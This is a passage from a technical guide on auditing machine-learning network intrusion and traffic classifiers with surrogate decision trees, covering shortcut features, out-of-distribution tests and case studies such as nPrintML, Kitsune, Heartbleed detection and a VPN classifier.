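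Some steps take much longer than others. By default, a report runs 50 inner rounds and 10 outer rounds, so extracting the first surrogate means fitting 500 trees, each on a sample half the size of the training data. The default number of outer rounds is 10 in the function's signature but 5 in its description, so setting it explicitly is best. If every round of feature removal uses the same settings, ten rounds add another 5,000 trees. Retraining can take even longer. If a detector takes two hours to train, ten rounds take 20 hours, not counting the time to fit the trees.

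A lighter run is enough for a first look. Trustee's *TrustReport for Classification*, a worked example using flower measurements, uses five rounds of removal and fits 50 trees per surrogate, each from 30% of the training data. It saves the finished report and loads it on later runs instead of repeating the work. Trustee's *TrustReport for Regression* does the same for a neural network with numeric outputs and sets `is_classify` to False.

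The user can supply separate training and test sets instead of letting the class split the data at random. This lets the user hold out whole recording sessions.

### When the auditor can only query the model

The classification example passes an untrained random forest to `TrustReport`, which trains it. An auditor examining a detector already in service should set `skip_retrain` to True so that the model stays unchanged. This setting is also necessary when a vendor allows queries but no access to the training process, and it can help with models that are hard to retrain automatically. According to the documentation, retraining can be "troublesome" outside scikit-learn, especially with AutoGluon, the library behind nPrintML.

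Without retraining the detector, an auditor can't produce the feature-removal curve, which shows how well the detector performs when trained without the features it relies on most. The auditor can still run two weaker tests. The first is to fit a new surrogate without a suspect column, using the `use_features` setting, while the black box still receives every column. If fidelity stays high, other columns carry the same information about the black box's decisions, and the new tree shows which ones. The second is to change the suspect values in the input and check whether the black box's outputs change. Neither test can show what a retrained detector would learn instead.

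### A mock report, read in order

The following invented report, with a simplified layout, is for a random forest that detects cryptocurrency mining on company machines. Fidelity is the F1-score on the mining class, measured on held-out flows. The detector flags 20% of these flows.

```
DETECTOR   random forest, 40 features               F1 0.99
TREE       full: 61 nodes, 9 features               fidelity 0.98
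           pruned (k = 3): 5 nodes, 2 features      fidelity 0.95

BRANCHES   window > 46,720                          -> benign  75%
           window <= 46,720, duration > 300 s       -> mining  19%
           window <= 46,720, duration <= 300 s      -> benign   6%

REMOVAL    nothing removed                          F1 0.99
           window removed                           F1 0.99
           TCP header length also removed           F1 0.90
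           duration also removed                    F1 0.74

VALUES     window = 29,200          mining 100%     benign 6%
           duration > 300 s         mining 93%      benign 8%
           longest duration         mining 600 s    benign 9 hours
```

**Fidelity and size.** The pruned tree has only three rules, and its fidelity of 0.95 is high enough to make them worth reading. For every 10,000 flows, the detector raises 2,000 alarms. The tree reproduces about 1,860 of them, misses 140 and raises about 40 of its own. It is therefore a good guide to the detector's main behaviour but can't explain every alarm.

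Some trees fail this first check. *IDSForge* (2026) applied Trustee to an autoencoder, which detects anomalies by reconstruction error, as Kitsune does. The surrogate disagreed with the autoencoder on 40.44% to 53.15% of flows, so its branches reveal very little about the detector. On CIC-IDS-2017, the surrogate labelled 99.81% of attacks correctly but only 38.44% of benign flows. According to the paper, this is because a single tree can approximate the autoencoder's boundary only coarsely. The setup also made Trustee's task harder, because the explainers had access only to benign flows, which contain few examples of what the autoencoder flags. However, another rule-extraction method, SCD-Tree, disagreed with the autoencoder on only 5.25% to 7.17% of flows under the same restriction.

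The largest branch in the mock report classifies 75% of flows as benign after a single test of window size. This suggests that the detector would miss a miner on a machine with a large window, a worrying prediction that can be checked on the detector itself. The second branch covers nearly all the alarms and requires both a small window and a long connection.

The window is the amount of data a machine offers to receive at the start of a TCP connection. An expert would know that the operating system usually sets it. The threshold of 46,720 is halfway between 29,200 and 64,240, which are defaults on some versions of Linux and Windows, so the detector may be recognising the miners' operating system instead of mining itself.

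Duration is easier to justify, because mining software keeps a connection open to the server that gives it work. But remote logins also stay open for a long time, so duration alone would cause false alarms.

It is best to ask the expert about the features before revealing the detector's score, because people who have seen an F1 of 0.99 are more likely to invent reasons why a strange rule makes sense. But an unfamiliar rule isn't always a fault. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that experts might learn a new way of making decisions from a model.

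In the feature-removal curve, removing the window does not change the retrained detector's F1-score. The detector relies instead on the TCP header length, which also depends on the operating system because different systems include different optional fields. Removing both features lowers F1 to 0.90. This score may be closer to how well the detector recognises mining itself, although some of the other 38 features could also reveal the operating system.

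Every mining flow has a window of exactly 29,200, so the miners probably all ran on one machine or on identical ones. None of their connections lasted longer than 600 seconds, which suggests that someone stopped each session after ten minutes. Real miners can stay connected for hours. The tree would still flag them, because its rule has no upper limit on duration, but the random forest was not trained on any mining flows that long and might not flag them.

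The next step is to compare these values with traffic from the company's own network. Unlabelled traffic is enough to show how common a window of 29,200 is there. If most of the company's servers use that value, the detector will probably raise many false alarms on long connections from them. Checking the values for mining traffic requires recordings of miners on other machines.

Given these findings, the leading suspicion is that the detector relies on a shortcut based on the operating system. An analyst could test this by changing the window and header length in some mining flows and querying the detector again.

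### Three warning signs and their innocent explanations

Jacobs and colleagues link each of the three faults to a sign in the report, but a sound detector's report can also show any of these signs.

**Few features (shortcut).** If a tree needs only a few features, even for just one class, the classifier may have learned a shortcut, or the problem may be easy. For example, packet rate alone may identify a crude flood, and a fixed threshold could then replace the whole detector.

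The number of features means little without the fidelity score, because pruning removes features from any large tree. With k = 3, the pruned tree will usually use few features even if the detector is very complicated. A low feature count is therefore most informative when the pruned tree has high fidelity, or when the full tree also uses few features.

Accuracy normally falls when a model loses important features. If it barely changes, Jacobs and colleagues take this as a strong indication of spurious correlations, especially in datasets with many features. But a dataset can also contain several valid measurements of the same thing. Without the one-minute packet count, for example, Kitsune can still use the ten-second count. Removing the count for every time window at once gives a more informative curve. The expert should then check which features the model uses instead, since a second measure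 of traffic volume is less suspicious than a second clue to the operating system.

A steep fall in accuracy doesn't show that the detector is sound either. If a dataset has one artefact in a single column, removing that column could make accuracy collapse. The size of the fall shows how much the detector's score depended on the feature, but someone still has to decide whether the feature is legitimate. The auditor should also recalculate the curve for each important class, since an average can hide the result for a rare attack.

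**Unrealistic feature values (out-of-distribution failure).** The report plots the values of the features in the main branches, and the reader looks for values that real traffic would not produce. Jacobs and colleagues consider this check especially useful for network data, because protocols largely determine normal values and simple test setups leave recognisable artefacts. A narrow range can also be normal. For example, DNS queries nearly always go to port 53, and a factory full of identical sensors produces uniform traffic. The reader should therefore compare the values with traffic on the network where the detector will run rather than with the internet as a whole.

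These plots show one feature at a time, so they can miss unrealistic combinations of values. Packet sizes and durations might each match real traffic, even though the dataset has no long connections with small packets. Plotting pairs of features from the same branch would reveal some of these gaps.

### What the report leaves to the expert

The report contains no verdict or overall trust score. Fidelity is not a trust score, since even the flawed VPN classifier had a surrogate with perfect fidelity. The report alone is generally not enough for a diagnosis, so in the user guide by Jacobs and colleagues, the expert reads the report and then carries out a validation step by altering the model, its features or the data.

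It is unknown how well operators read these reports. Jacobs and colleagues called for carefully designed studies of how much network operators and security experts trust black-box models, but nobody appears to have published such a study of the trust report since. Jacobs's thesis includes a user study with 26 participants, but it tested Lumi, a chat tool that turns plain-language requests into network settings.

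Related work suggests that presentation matters. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which concerns analysts who sort alarms in a security operations centre, finds that badly aligned displays of a model's confidence can increase the rate of missed attacks even when the detector stays the same. The paper validates its method with two kinds of classifier on a public dataset and does not address surrogate trees.

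A study of the trust report should measure more than trust, because a neat tree could make people trust a bad detector. A better test would be to give operators reports on detectors with and without planted faults, then count the faults the operators find and the sound detectors they reject. Comparing their results with those of a control group that sees only the detectors' test scores would show how much the report helps.

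Automation has also made limited progress. Trustee has an `aggregate` option that is meant to group the most important features by their values, but it "does not always work properly", according to the documentation. *Bias in the Shadows* looks for potential shortcut features in network traffic data, which could give the expert a list of columns to check against the tree. The expert would still have to decide which of them are legitimate for the task.

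*Beyond Measurement Metrics*, which proposes a human-centred way of checking traffic classifiers, found that shortcut behaviour depends heavily on the application. A combination of port and protocol may identify one application in a dataset but do little to identify another, so a fixed list of forbidden features would not be enough. Software could flag that combination whenever it appears in a top branch, but someone who knows the application and how the data was recorded would still have to interpret it.

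## Testing for shortcuts and spurious correlations

A suspicious rule in a surrogate tree is a guess about the black box, and analysts have two common ways to test it. They can change the suspect feature in some inputs, send these inputs to the same trained model and see whether its outputs change. Or they can delete the feature from the dataset, retrain the model and compare the scores.

### Two tests and what they measure

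Altering a feature and re-querying tests the existing model. Removing the feature and retraining produces a new model, so this mostly tests the dataset, namely whether the remaining features predict the labels as well as before.

Suppose every attack in a dataset goes to port 4444 and arrives with a time-to-live value of 63, while benign flows have neither trait. One detector looks only at the port. It misses every attack if the port is changed, but a version retrained without the port can still catch them all by using the time-to-live value. A second detector raises an alarm if either trait is present. Changing only the port of an attack flow doesn't stop the alarm, even though the detector uses the port, so an analyst would have to change both features.

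| Score after altering the feature | Score after removing it and retraining | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| falls | stays the same | the model relies on the feature, but the dataset offers a substitute |
| falls | falls | the model relies on the feature, and nothing else in the dataset fully replaces it |
| stays the same | stays the same | the model ignores the feature or has a backup for it |
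| stays the same | falls | the alteration left the information in place, or the two training runs differ by chance |

A model's score can also fall in the first test because the altered inputs are unlike anything in its training data. *Shortcut in Generalization* tests for this by scoring models with original data, with altered test data only, and with altered data for both training and testing. Setting IP addresses to zero in the test data alone lowered the F1 scores of YaTC and NetMamba, two neural networks pretrained on raw traffic, by 11 to 13 percentage points. Almost all of this loss disappeared when the addresses were also set to zero in the training data. Even then, ET-BERT, a similar model, stayed 47.1 points below its original score on CSTNET-TLS 1.3, a dataset of encrypted web traffic, so it did not learn an adequate substitute for the addresses there.

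YaTC and NetMamba may have relied on addresses at first and then recovered by using other features once retrained. Alternatively, the original models may have done worse only because zeroed addresses were unlike their training data. Retraining can't distinguish between these explanations. A more informative test uses replacement values that appear in the training data, for example by swapping addresses between flows of different classes.

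The choice of replacement can make a large difference. When *Bias in the Shadows* tested NetMamba on the ISCX VPN dataset, replacing addresses and ports with zeros lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 83.1%, while replacing them with random values lowered it to 78.2%. Jacobs and colleagues also warn that altered inputs should still be realistic and ones the model ought to be able to handle. For instance, a tester who changes a port has to change it consistently in every packet of the flow.

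*Beyond Measurement Metrics* reports both tests for one neural network, which identified applications from the first 600 bytes of each packet. With IP addresses hidden, its accuracy was 93.6%. Hiding the ports and the TCP sequence and acknowledgement numbers as well, but only at test time, lowered it to 50.2%. A network retrained without these fields reached 91.1%. Together, the results show that the original network was very sensitive to these fields, although the other bytes predicted the application almost as well. A few of the fields were also enough by themselves, since a separate model that received only the two ports and the sequence number scored 93.3%.

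### The VPN classifier

The VPN classifier with the three-question tree is a one-dimensional convolutional network, a type that looks for short patterns along a sequence. Its input is the first 784 bytes of a recorded session, and each byte is a feature. Jacobs and colleagues extracted this tree, which needed no pruning:

```
byte 49 <= 17
    byte 43 <= 1      -> non-VPN    1%
    byte 43 > 1       -> VPN       32%
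byte 49 > 17
    byte 47 <= 251    -> non-VPN   66%
    byte 47 > 251     -> VPN        1%
```

The tree's fidelity (F1) was 1, and the first question alone would reproduce about 98% of the decisions.

The layout of the samples helps explain the rules. The first 40 bytes are metadata written by the recording software. In non-VPN samples, an Ethernet header comes next, which holds the hardware addresses of the two machines on the local network. About 90% of the VPN samples have no Ethernet header, so their IP header starts at byte 40. From byte 40 on, the same byte position therefore holds different information in the two classes.

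| Byte | VPN sample without an Ethernet header | Non-VPN sample |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | part of the packet's length | fourth byte of the destination's hardware address |
| 47 | part of the fragment offset | second byte of the sender's hardware address |
| 49 | protocol number (6 for TCP, 17 for UDP) | fourth byte of the sender's hardware address |

(Jacobs and colleagues give the two meanings of byte 47 the other way round, but this conflicts with the layout they describe.)

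The VPN traffic in the dataset uses only TCP or UDP, so byte 49 is 6 or 17 in a VPN sample without an Ethernet header. In a non-VPN sample, byte 49 is an arbitrary part of a hardware address and is usually larger than 17. Two of the non-VPN machines happened to have 13 and 2 in that position, so the tree needs its second split to separate them from the VPN samples. These values are unrelated to tunnelling, and the rule would fail on VPN traffic recorded with Ethernet headers.

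Jacobs and colleagues doubted that the network relied only on the tree's three tests, so they altered the inputs and queried the same network again. First they overwrote bytes 43, 47 and 49 of the VPN samples to mimic random non-VPN samples. If the network followed the tree's rules, it would misclassify every VPN sample. Then they altered whole ranges of bytes.

| Altered bytes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
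|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes had no effect. The tree had correctly revealed misaligned headers as a shortcut, but the network could exploit them in other ways.

Jacobs and colleagues write that these alternatives are just as easy to identify, and the two sample inputs they print contain a likely one. In the file format of these recordings, bytes 20 to 23 encode the type of header that starts each packet. Byte 23 is 1 in the sample with an Ethernet header and 101 in the sample without one. A network could therefore recognise most VPN samples from this code without reading any traffic. The code lies outside bytes 32 to 63 but inside bytes 0 to 63, which may partly explain why the second alteration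 did more damage.

The tree doesn't use byte 23 because CART splits on byte 49, which is slightly more accurate, and byte 23 then adds almost nothing. VPN samples make up about a third of the data and a tenth of them have Ethernet headers, so a rule based on byte 23 would classify about 97% of the samples correctly, compared with about 98% for byte 49. A neural network has no such reason to choose one byte and can use both.

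The scores in the last row of the table (precision 0.753, recall 0.555, F1 0.398) are close to what a model would get by putting nearly every sample into one class. Jacobs and colleagues compare the result to flipping a coin, but a coin would have an F1 of about 0.5. The scores could have dropped because the network lost its shortcuts or because the 128 altered bytes were unlike anything in its training data. Those bytes also include packet lengths, ports and the start of the payload, some of which might legitimately help to recognise a VPN. The drop shows that the network depends on the first sixth of its input, but the evidence that it relies on a shortcut comes from the known difference in layout.

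Retraining on samples that all begin with the IP header would make that case stronger. The new network could not use the misalignment, so any fall in its score would show how much the original score depended on it. The network in *Beyond Measurement Metrics* took inputs of this kind from the same dataset and still scored above 90%. However, it identified applications instead of VPN use, and its sensitivity to ports and sequence numbers suggests that it had other identifiers to rely on.

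### nPrintML and the time-to-live field

nPrintML, the intrusion detector that takes individual header bits as input, has 4,480 features. Jacobs and colleagues reproduced its F1-score of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017 and extracted a tree with a fidelity of 0.999. The top questions in the tree were about bits of the time-to-live field. The sender sets this field to a starting value that depends on its operating system, and each router on the way subtracts one.

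These bits were useful because the benign traffic came from hosts inside the recorded network and the attacks came from outside it. Most attacks came from a machine running Kali Linux, which sets an initial TTL of 64, and the DDoS attack came from Windows 8.1, which sets it to 128. The following table assumes that attack packets crossed one router before reaching the recording point and that packets from inside crossed none.

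| Sender | Value when recorded | In binary |
|---|---|---|
| inside host starting at 64 | 64 | 01000000 |
| inside host starting at 128 | 128 | 10000000 |
| outside attacker, Kali Linux | 63 | 00111111 |
| outside attacker, Windows 8.1 | 127 | 01111111 |

The third bit from the left is 1 for both attackers and 0 for both inside hosts, for any number of routers from 1 to 32. Among the attackers, the second bit separates Windows from Kali Linux. These two bits are enough to sort the traffic into benign, DDoS and other attacks. (Jacobs and colleagues print 64 and 128 as 00100000 and 01000000, which are 32 and 64, but their explanation works with the correct values.) A detector that uses these bits would have trouble recognizing an infected machine inside the network, because its packets would look benign.

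For the second test, Jacobs and colleagues set the time-to-live bits to −1, the value for a missing bit, retrained the model, extracted a new tree and removed the features that had become prominent. They repeated this until only the bits of the TCP options field were left. The F1-score was still 0.990, and the trees still separated the classes with single bits.

They blame the size of the feature space, and a rough calculation shows how it can produce chance matches. Suppose a dataset comes from ten recording sessions, some benign and some malicious, and a certain bit is constant within each session but otherwise random. The probability that it matches the labels perfectly, or is their exact opposite, is 2 × (1/2)^10, or 1 in 512. Among 4,480 such bits, about nine would be expected to separate the classes by chance. With 20 sessions, the expected number falls below 0.01. Recording more flows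 in the same ten sessions would not help, because each bit would keep its value in each session.

### Does redundancy prove that a correlation is spurious?

A score of 0.990 without the model's best features doesn't by itself show that the remaining correlations are accidental, although it looks suspicious. Attack tools often build their own packets, so an unusual set of TCP options can be a real trait of a tool, if an easily changed one. The option bits also carry some information about a flow's length and protocol, because they are all −1 when a packet is missing or isn't TCP. That information can be legitimate evidence.

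Results in *Shortcut in Generalization* support this objection. The paper removed eight header fields in the ISCX VPN dataset, one at a time, and retrained a simple linear classifier after each removal. No removal lowered performance by more than 1.2 points. That was true of IP addresses and ports, but also of packet length, which is a much more legitimate feature. If a small loss proved that a correlation was spurious, the correlation with packet length would have to be spurious too.

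The same paper has a more discriminating test, which trains a classifier on a single field and compares splitting the data by packet with splitting it by flow. Splitting by flow ensures that no flow has packets in both the training and test sets. A classifier trained only on the destination port scored 48.0 points lower with the flow split than with the packet split, while one trained only on packet length scored 10.8 points lower. The port was mostly helping the classifier recognise flows from the training set.

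Jacobs and colleagues also tested nPrintML on traffic from another network. They installed Suricata, an intrusion detection system, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and recorded about 12 hours of campus traffic. The test set had 1,344 flows that Suricata flagged as denial-of-service attempts, 1,366 of the nine million flows it flagged as port scans, and 1,337 flows that raised no alert, which they labelled benign.

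| Class | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| benign | 0.722 | 0.653 | 0.806 |
| denial of service | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| port scan | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.143 |
| average | 0.282 | 0.256 | 0.315 |

The model got about 31% of the flows right. Calling every flow benign would have got 33% right.

The tree helps to explain why the model missed 86% of the port scans on the campus network. In many port scans, the attacker sends a single packet to see whether a port answers. When a flow has fewer than five packets, nPrintML sets the features of the missing packets to −1. One branch of the tree identifies port scans by checking whether a TCP option bit in the second packet is −1. Jacobs and colleagues found that most port scans in the data published by nPrintML's developers had only one packet, although they had more in the original recordings. The model had learned to classify flows without a second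 packet as port scans. On the campus network, most scans had a second packet, a reset that the attacker sends to avoid triggering a defence against connection floods.

The scores are further evidence for this rule. The precision and recall that Jacobs and colleagues report imply that the model labelled about 1,650 flows as benign and 1,630 as port scans, although they write that it called most flows benign and a few port scans. Only about 195 of the 1,630 were real scans. Even if every misclassified benign flow was among the other flows labelled as scans, at least 1,150 must have been denial-of-service flows. The rule would produce this result if those flows had only one packet each, as is common in a flood of connection requests.

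The tree doesn't fully explain why the model misses the campus scans. A reset packet usually carries no TCP options, so the bit the tree tests would be −1 for most of these scans too, and the tree would still label them "port scan". The model probably also uses other bits of the second packet, which are −1 only when the whole packet is missing. An analyst could check this by deleting the second packet from the campus scans and querying the model again. If the explanation is right, the model should start to recognise them.

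The campus test therefore shows that the patterns in CIC-IDS-2017 fail on real traffic, which retraining could not show. It doesn't show which pattern caused each error. The campus differed from the dataset in its attackers, tools, network layout and year, and the labels came from Suricata, which can miss attacks and raise false alarms. The time-to-live explanation is based on the documented positions of the machines, and the port-scan explanation is based on directly inspecting the training flows. Each is better evidence of a spurious correlation than the score of 0.990.

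Jacobs and colleagues are more cautious about Iisy, a classifier that identifies internet-connected devices from their traffic. Its surrogate tree had a fidelity of 0.99, and they mark the model as "likely shortcut learning".

### Recent studies of traffic classifiers

Several groups have since looked for the same faults, mostly without surrogate trees. *Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025) systematises the research on classifiers that work from raw packets. *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, January 2025) is an audit by the group behind Trustee. The table compares these two papers with three from 2026.

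| Study | What it tested | Method | Surrogate tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willinger and colleagues | nine published models | Trustee and expert inspection | yes |
| Wickramasinghe and colleagues | ET-BERT and YaTC | hiding fields and retraining | no |
| *Bias in the Shadows* | 19 datasets, then NetMamba and an ordinary decision tree | ranking fields by their link to the label, then hiding them | no |
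| *Beyond Measurement Metrics* | the ISCX VPN dataset and a neural network | counting identifiers, hiding fields, maps of influential bytes, expert judgment | no |
| *Shortcut in Generalization* | a linear classifier, ET-BERT, YaTC and NetMamba | removing fields and changing the split | no |

Wickramasinghe and colleagues used protocol standards to decide which fields a classifier shouldn't need, then ran 348 experiments in which they hid such fields and retrained the model each time. Hiding hardware addresses, IP addresses and ports lowered ET-BERT's average accuracy on ten classes from 0.96 to 0.51 and YaTC's from 0.90 to 0.62. Other fields mattered less, and randomising those that stay nearly constant within a session, such as the high digits of TCP sequence numbers, lowered accuracy by another five or six points.

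They also used retraining to test some researchers' belief that classifiers can pick up faint patterns in encrypted data. Given only the encrypted payload, ET-BERT had an accuracy of 0.12 and YaTC 0.30, where guessing would give 0.10. Replacing the payload with random bytes of the same length left both figures unchanged. YaTC improved to 0.39 when every payload byte had the same value, presumably because the length was then easier to detect. The models were using only the number of encrypted bytes. A remove-and-retrain test can support a fairly strong conclusion here because the experimenters replaced the whole suspected source of information and knew what should remain.

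Retraining results still depend on the setup. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that ET-BERT lost only two points on single packets from CSTNET-TLS 1.3 when addresses and ports were randomized. *Shortcut in Generalization* also used single packets from that dataset, but reported a loss of 47.1 points when only the addresses were set to zero. Wickramasinghe and colleagues used ten of the dataset's 120 classes, which could matter, as could other differences between the experiments.

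Wickramasinghe and colleagues also report that 98.9% of the sessions in the ISCX VPN dataset are unencrypted, which would mean that many "encrypted traffic" classifiers learned from readable data. The figure may be too high, because their script counts a session as encrypted only if it uses TLS or the related protocols DTLS and QUIC, and the dataset also contains file transfers encrypted with SSH.

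*Bias in the Shadows* identifies possible shortcuts without using a model. Its tool, BiasSeeker, scores each header field from 0 to 1 by how much it reveals about the label, corrected for chance agreement. An expert then judges which of the top-scoring fields have no meaningful connection to the class. IP addresses and ports scored near the top in all three tasks (VPN, malware and application classification). The paper argues that methods such as Trustee depend too much on the model and explanation technique used.

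Because of that independence, a high score shows only that a model could use a field, and the model must be tested to find out whether it does. The ranking can also miss shortcuts that combine several fields. Suppose two bits are each 0 or 1 equally often in both classes, but they differ in every attack and match in every benign flow. Each bit alone scores 0, yet together they determine the label. CART has a similar weakness because it also evaluates one split at a time, but once a tree splits on either bit, splitting on the other separates the classes completely.

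Changing the train-test split can expose faults that no list of fields would reveal. When *Shortcut in Generalization* put all flows started by the same machine into either the training set or the test set, YaTC's F1 on the ISCX VPN dataset fell from 78.3% to 23.2%, and NetMamba's from 72.6% to 23.6%. Duplicate flows are another such fault. In *When Simple Model Just Works*, Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025) gave each flow the label of the most similar training flow, using only the sizes, directions and timing of the first packets. On CIC-IDS-2017, this came within 0.09 percentage points of the best published result. They found that most of their 12 datasets consisted largely of flows with identical packet sequences, which common splitting methods put into both the training and test sets.

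Willinger and colleagues examined nine models from eight papers, judged none of them credible, and traced every fault to the training data. Seven of the models came from the original Trustee study, and the new ones are ET-BERT and YaTC. The sample came from an informal search for reproducible papers with F1-scores near 1, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all traffic classifiers is faulty. The cases still show that a near-perfect score offers little protection against such faults.

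The evidence on the two new cases comes from *netFound* (Guthula, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2023), which presents a competing model. They noticed that in Crossmarket, a dataset of 210 mobile apps, all flows from one app were recorded at nearly the same time, so a model could identify the app from the TCP timestamps. With the timestamps randomised, the share of flows with the right app among the model's top ten guesses fell from 99.8% to 35.6% for ET-BERT and from 99.7% to 58.1% for YaTC. It isn't clear whether the models were trained with the original timestamps. Guthula and colleagues say that they were, and that only the test data was altered, but exactly the same scores appear in their main comparison, which they describe as using the dataset without the shortcut. If the models did train on the original timestamps, part of the fall may come from unfamiliar values; otherwise, the scores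 show how hard the task is without the timestamps.

Trees are more useful for finding faults that nobody thought to list than for finding familiar ones. An expert could have found the timestamps without a tree, and ports and addresses are on every list of suspected shortcuts. BiasSeeker first decodes each packet into named fields, which puts the Ethernet and IP headers back in their proper places. The VPN classifier's misaligned bytes would then show up only indirectly, as missing Ethernet fields, whereas a tree fitted to the classifier's own inputs puts byte 49 at the root. A check of header fields could also miss the port-scan rule, because the missing second packet isn't a header field.

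## Testing for failure on out-of-distribution traffic

When nPrintML failed on campus traffic, so much about the traffic had changed that the scores alone couldn't show which difference mattered. A surrogate tree identifies features the model may depend on. An analyst can then test one of those features by producing traffic in which it takes a different but realistic value.

### From the tree to a test set

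Jacobs and colleagues start with the features in the tree's top branches. The trust report plots the values of these features for each class. If all the flows of one attack cluster around a single value, either the attack always produces that value or the people who recorded it always ran it the same way. An analyst who knows the attack and the protocol can usually tell which. If the recording is the reason, the analyst generates new examples of the attack with other values and tests the unchanged model on them.

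The new examples must still be real instances of the attack that a real network could carry. Apart from the deliberate change, they should also resemble the original recording, which is hard to arrange in a new laboratory. It therefore helps to record a control batch there without the change. If the model detects the control batch but misses the changed one, the change is responsible. If it misses both, the cause may be the new machines or the software that calculates the features.

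Testing on out-of-distribution traffic shows whether a detector learned to recognise an attack or only one recording of it. Attackers differ in their tools and habits, so a detector that recognises only one recording is of little use, even against attackers who don't know the detector exists.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed is a flaw in how some web servers handle TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. TLS lets one computer send another a short "heartbeat" message along with its length, and the other sends the message back. A vulnerable server doesn't check the stated length, so if it exceeds the message's actual length, the server fills the rest of the reply with whatever comes next in its memory, which may include passwords.

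The random forest that Jacobs and colleagues trained on CIC-IDS-2017 seemed to recognise this attack perfectly. The root of its surrogate tree asks for the maximum backward packet length, which is the size of the largest packet the server sent back. Anything above about 12,000 bytes is Heartbleed. An expert would find this fairly reassuring, because an oversized reply is what the attack produces. (The exact threshold is less reassuring. A standard Ethernet packet carries at most 1,500 bytes, so the recording machine had probably joined several packets together before saving them, and a sensor that saves packets singly would report much smaller values.)

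Jacobs and colleagues then removed this feature from the dataset to see what would take its place. The total backward inter-arrival time, which is the sum of the gaps between the server's packets, separated the Heartbleed flows almost as well. Its use is harder to justify, since one request and one reply are enough to leak memory. The raw recording showed that the total was large because the attacker had never closed the connection between heartbeat messages.

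They generated 1,000 new Heartbleed flows with the same attack tool but closed each connection once the server had leaked data. The packet sizes stayed the same, but the total gap became much smaller. The forest labeled none of the new flows as Heartbleed, so its F1-score for the class fell to 0, from 1.0 on the held-out part of the dataset.

The score of 1.0 was weak evidence because it came from only three flows. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen) reports that CIC-IDS-2017 contains only 11 Heartbleed flows and that the software used to build the dataset cuts off a flow after 120 seconds. Together the flows cover at most 22 minutes, so all 11 could be slices of one long connection. If so, a random split would have put about eight slices of the same connection in the training set and three in the test set.

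The score of 0 also needs careful interpretation. The 1,000 new flows came from one tool with one change, so they are closer to one experiment repeated many times than to 1,000 separate attacks. Jacobs and colleagues don't report a control batch with the connections left open, so some other difference between the two laboratories could have contributed to the score. They also don't report which labels the forest gave the new flows, so it is unclear whether an operator would have seen no alarm or an alarm for the wrong attack.

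### The tree would have caught what the forest missed

The new flows had about the same maximum packet length as the old ones. As long as those lengths stayed above the threshold, the tree's root rule would have labelled all 1,000 flows Heartbleed, while the forest labelled none of them that way. Jacobs and colleagues don't mention that the tree, which had a fidelity of 0.99 on the dataset, would then have had a fidelity of 0 on the test they built to check it.

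This can happen because large packets and long connections always occurred together in the Heartbleed recording. A tree needs only one of the two features, and CART split on packet length. In a random forest, each split usually considers only a random subset of the features. With common default settings, that would be eight of the 78, so packet length would be available at only about one root in ten. But a long connection raises many of the other features, including the flow's duration and several statistics about the gaps between packets in each direction. Most trees in the forest may therefore have relied on timing and outvoted the rest once the connections became short.

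An expert who read only the pruned tree would have overestimated the forest. The tree's rule reflects a real symptom of the attack and would still have worked after the change that made the forest fail. Removing the top feature and looking again revealed the useful clue, a second feature that was unnecessary in the first tree. Running the tree on the new flows alongside the forest would also have been easy, and their complete disagreement would have shown immediately that the forest depended on something missing from the tree.

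### How Kitsune works

Kitsune, the anomaly detector, gave Jacobs and colleagues their second full case. It describes each packet with 115 statistics about recent traffic: 23 for each of five time windows, which range from 100 milliseconds to one minute. The windows have no sharp edges. Instead, a packet's contribution fades as it ages, and after t seconds it counts for

2^(−λt)

where λ sets the speed of fading. At λ = 1, the contribution halves every second, so a packet from three seconds ago counts as one-eighth of a packet. At λ = 0.01, the setting for the longest window, the same packet still counts almost fully. The simplest of the 23 statistics is the sum of these contributions, a fading packet count that Kitsune's developers call the weight. Others describe packet sizes and how two streams of traffic vary together.

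These statistics go to a set of autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Because they are trained only on normal traffic, they reconstruct unfamiliar traffic badly, which raises the anomaly score (the root mean squared error of the reconstruction). The process needs no examples of attacks, which makes such detectors appealing, but it also means that anything unusual can raise the score, whether or not it is related to an attack.

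### Testing Kitsune with slower attack traffic

Jacobs and colleagues examined Kitsune on a recording of Mirai in a network with nine household devices. They extracted a three-leaf tree with a fidelity of 0.94. Both of its splits use a fading count of packets from one source. One checks whether the count over roughly the past minute is above about 2,700, and the other checks whether the count over the past second and a half is above 139. The leaves predict scores of about 0.02, 5.3 and 12.5.

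An infected device normally scans for other vulnerable devices, exchanges messages with the attacker's server, and joins in floods against outside targets. The recording combines a flood with a very aggressive scan, in which the infected devices send masses of ARP requests (messages that ask which machine on the local network has a given address). Jacobs and colleagues put the packet rate during this scan at about six times the normal rate. Across the whole recording, the average rate was about 29 packets per second in the 70 benign minutes and 213 in the 50 minutes of attack. Arp and colleagues had already shown that a simple boxplot method detects this attack about as well as Kitsune does, and had doubted that the difference in volume would be so large on a real network.

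To check the tree, Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the ARP requests so that the packet rate stayed below a ceiling. They made three altered recordings, with ceilings drawn at random from 10–50, 30–70 and 50–90 packets per second. They kept the packet order and the times of the ARP replies unchanged. They then trained Kitsune on the same number of packets as before and compared its scores on the first 200,000 packets after training. The scores fell as the attack slowed, until they lay within the range for benign traffic and no alarm threshold could separate the attack from benign traffic.

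The tree did better here than in the Heartbleed case. For a steady stream, a count of 139 in the shorter window is roughly 95 packets per second, so all three altered recordings stay below that threshold. The tree therefore implies that the highest scores disappear, and Kitsune's scores did fall. Unlike the Heartbleed test, this one also has a natural control, because the original and altered recordings come from the same network.

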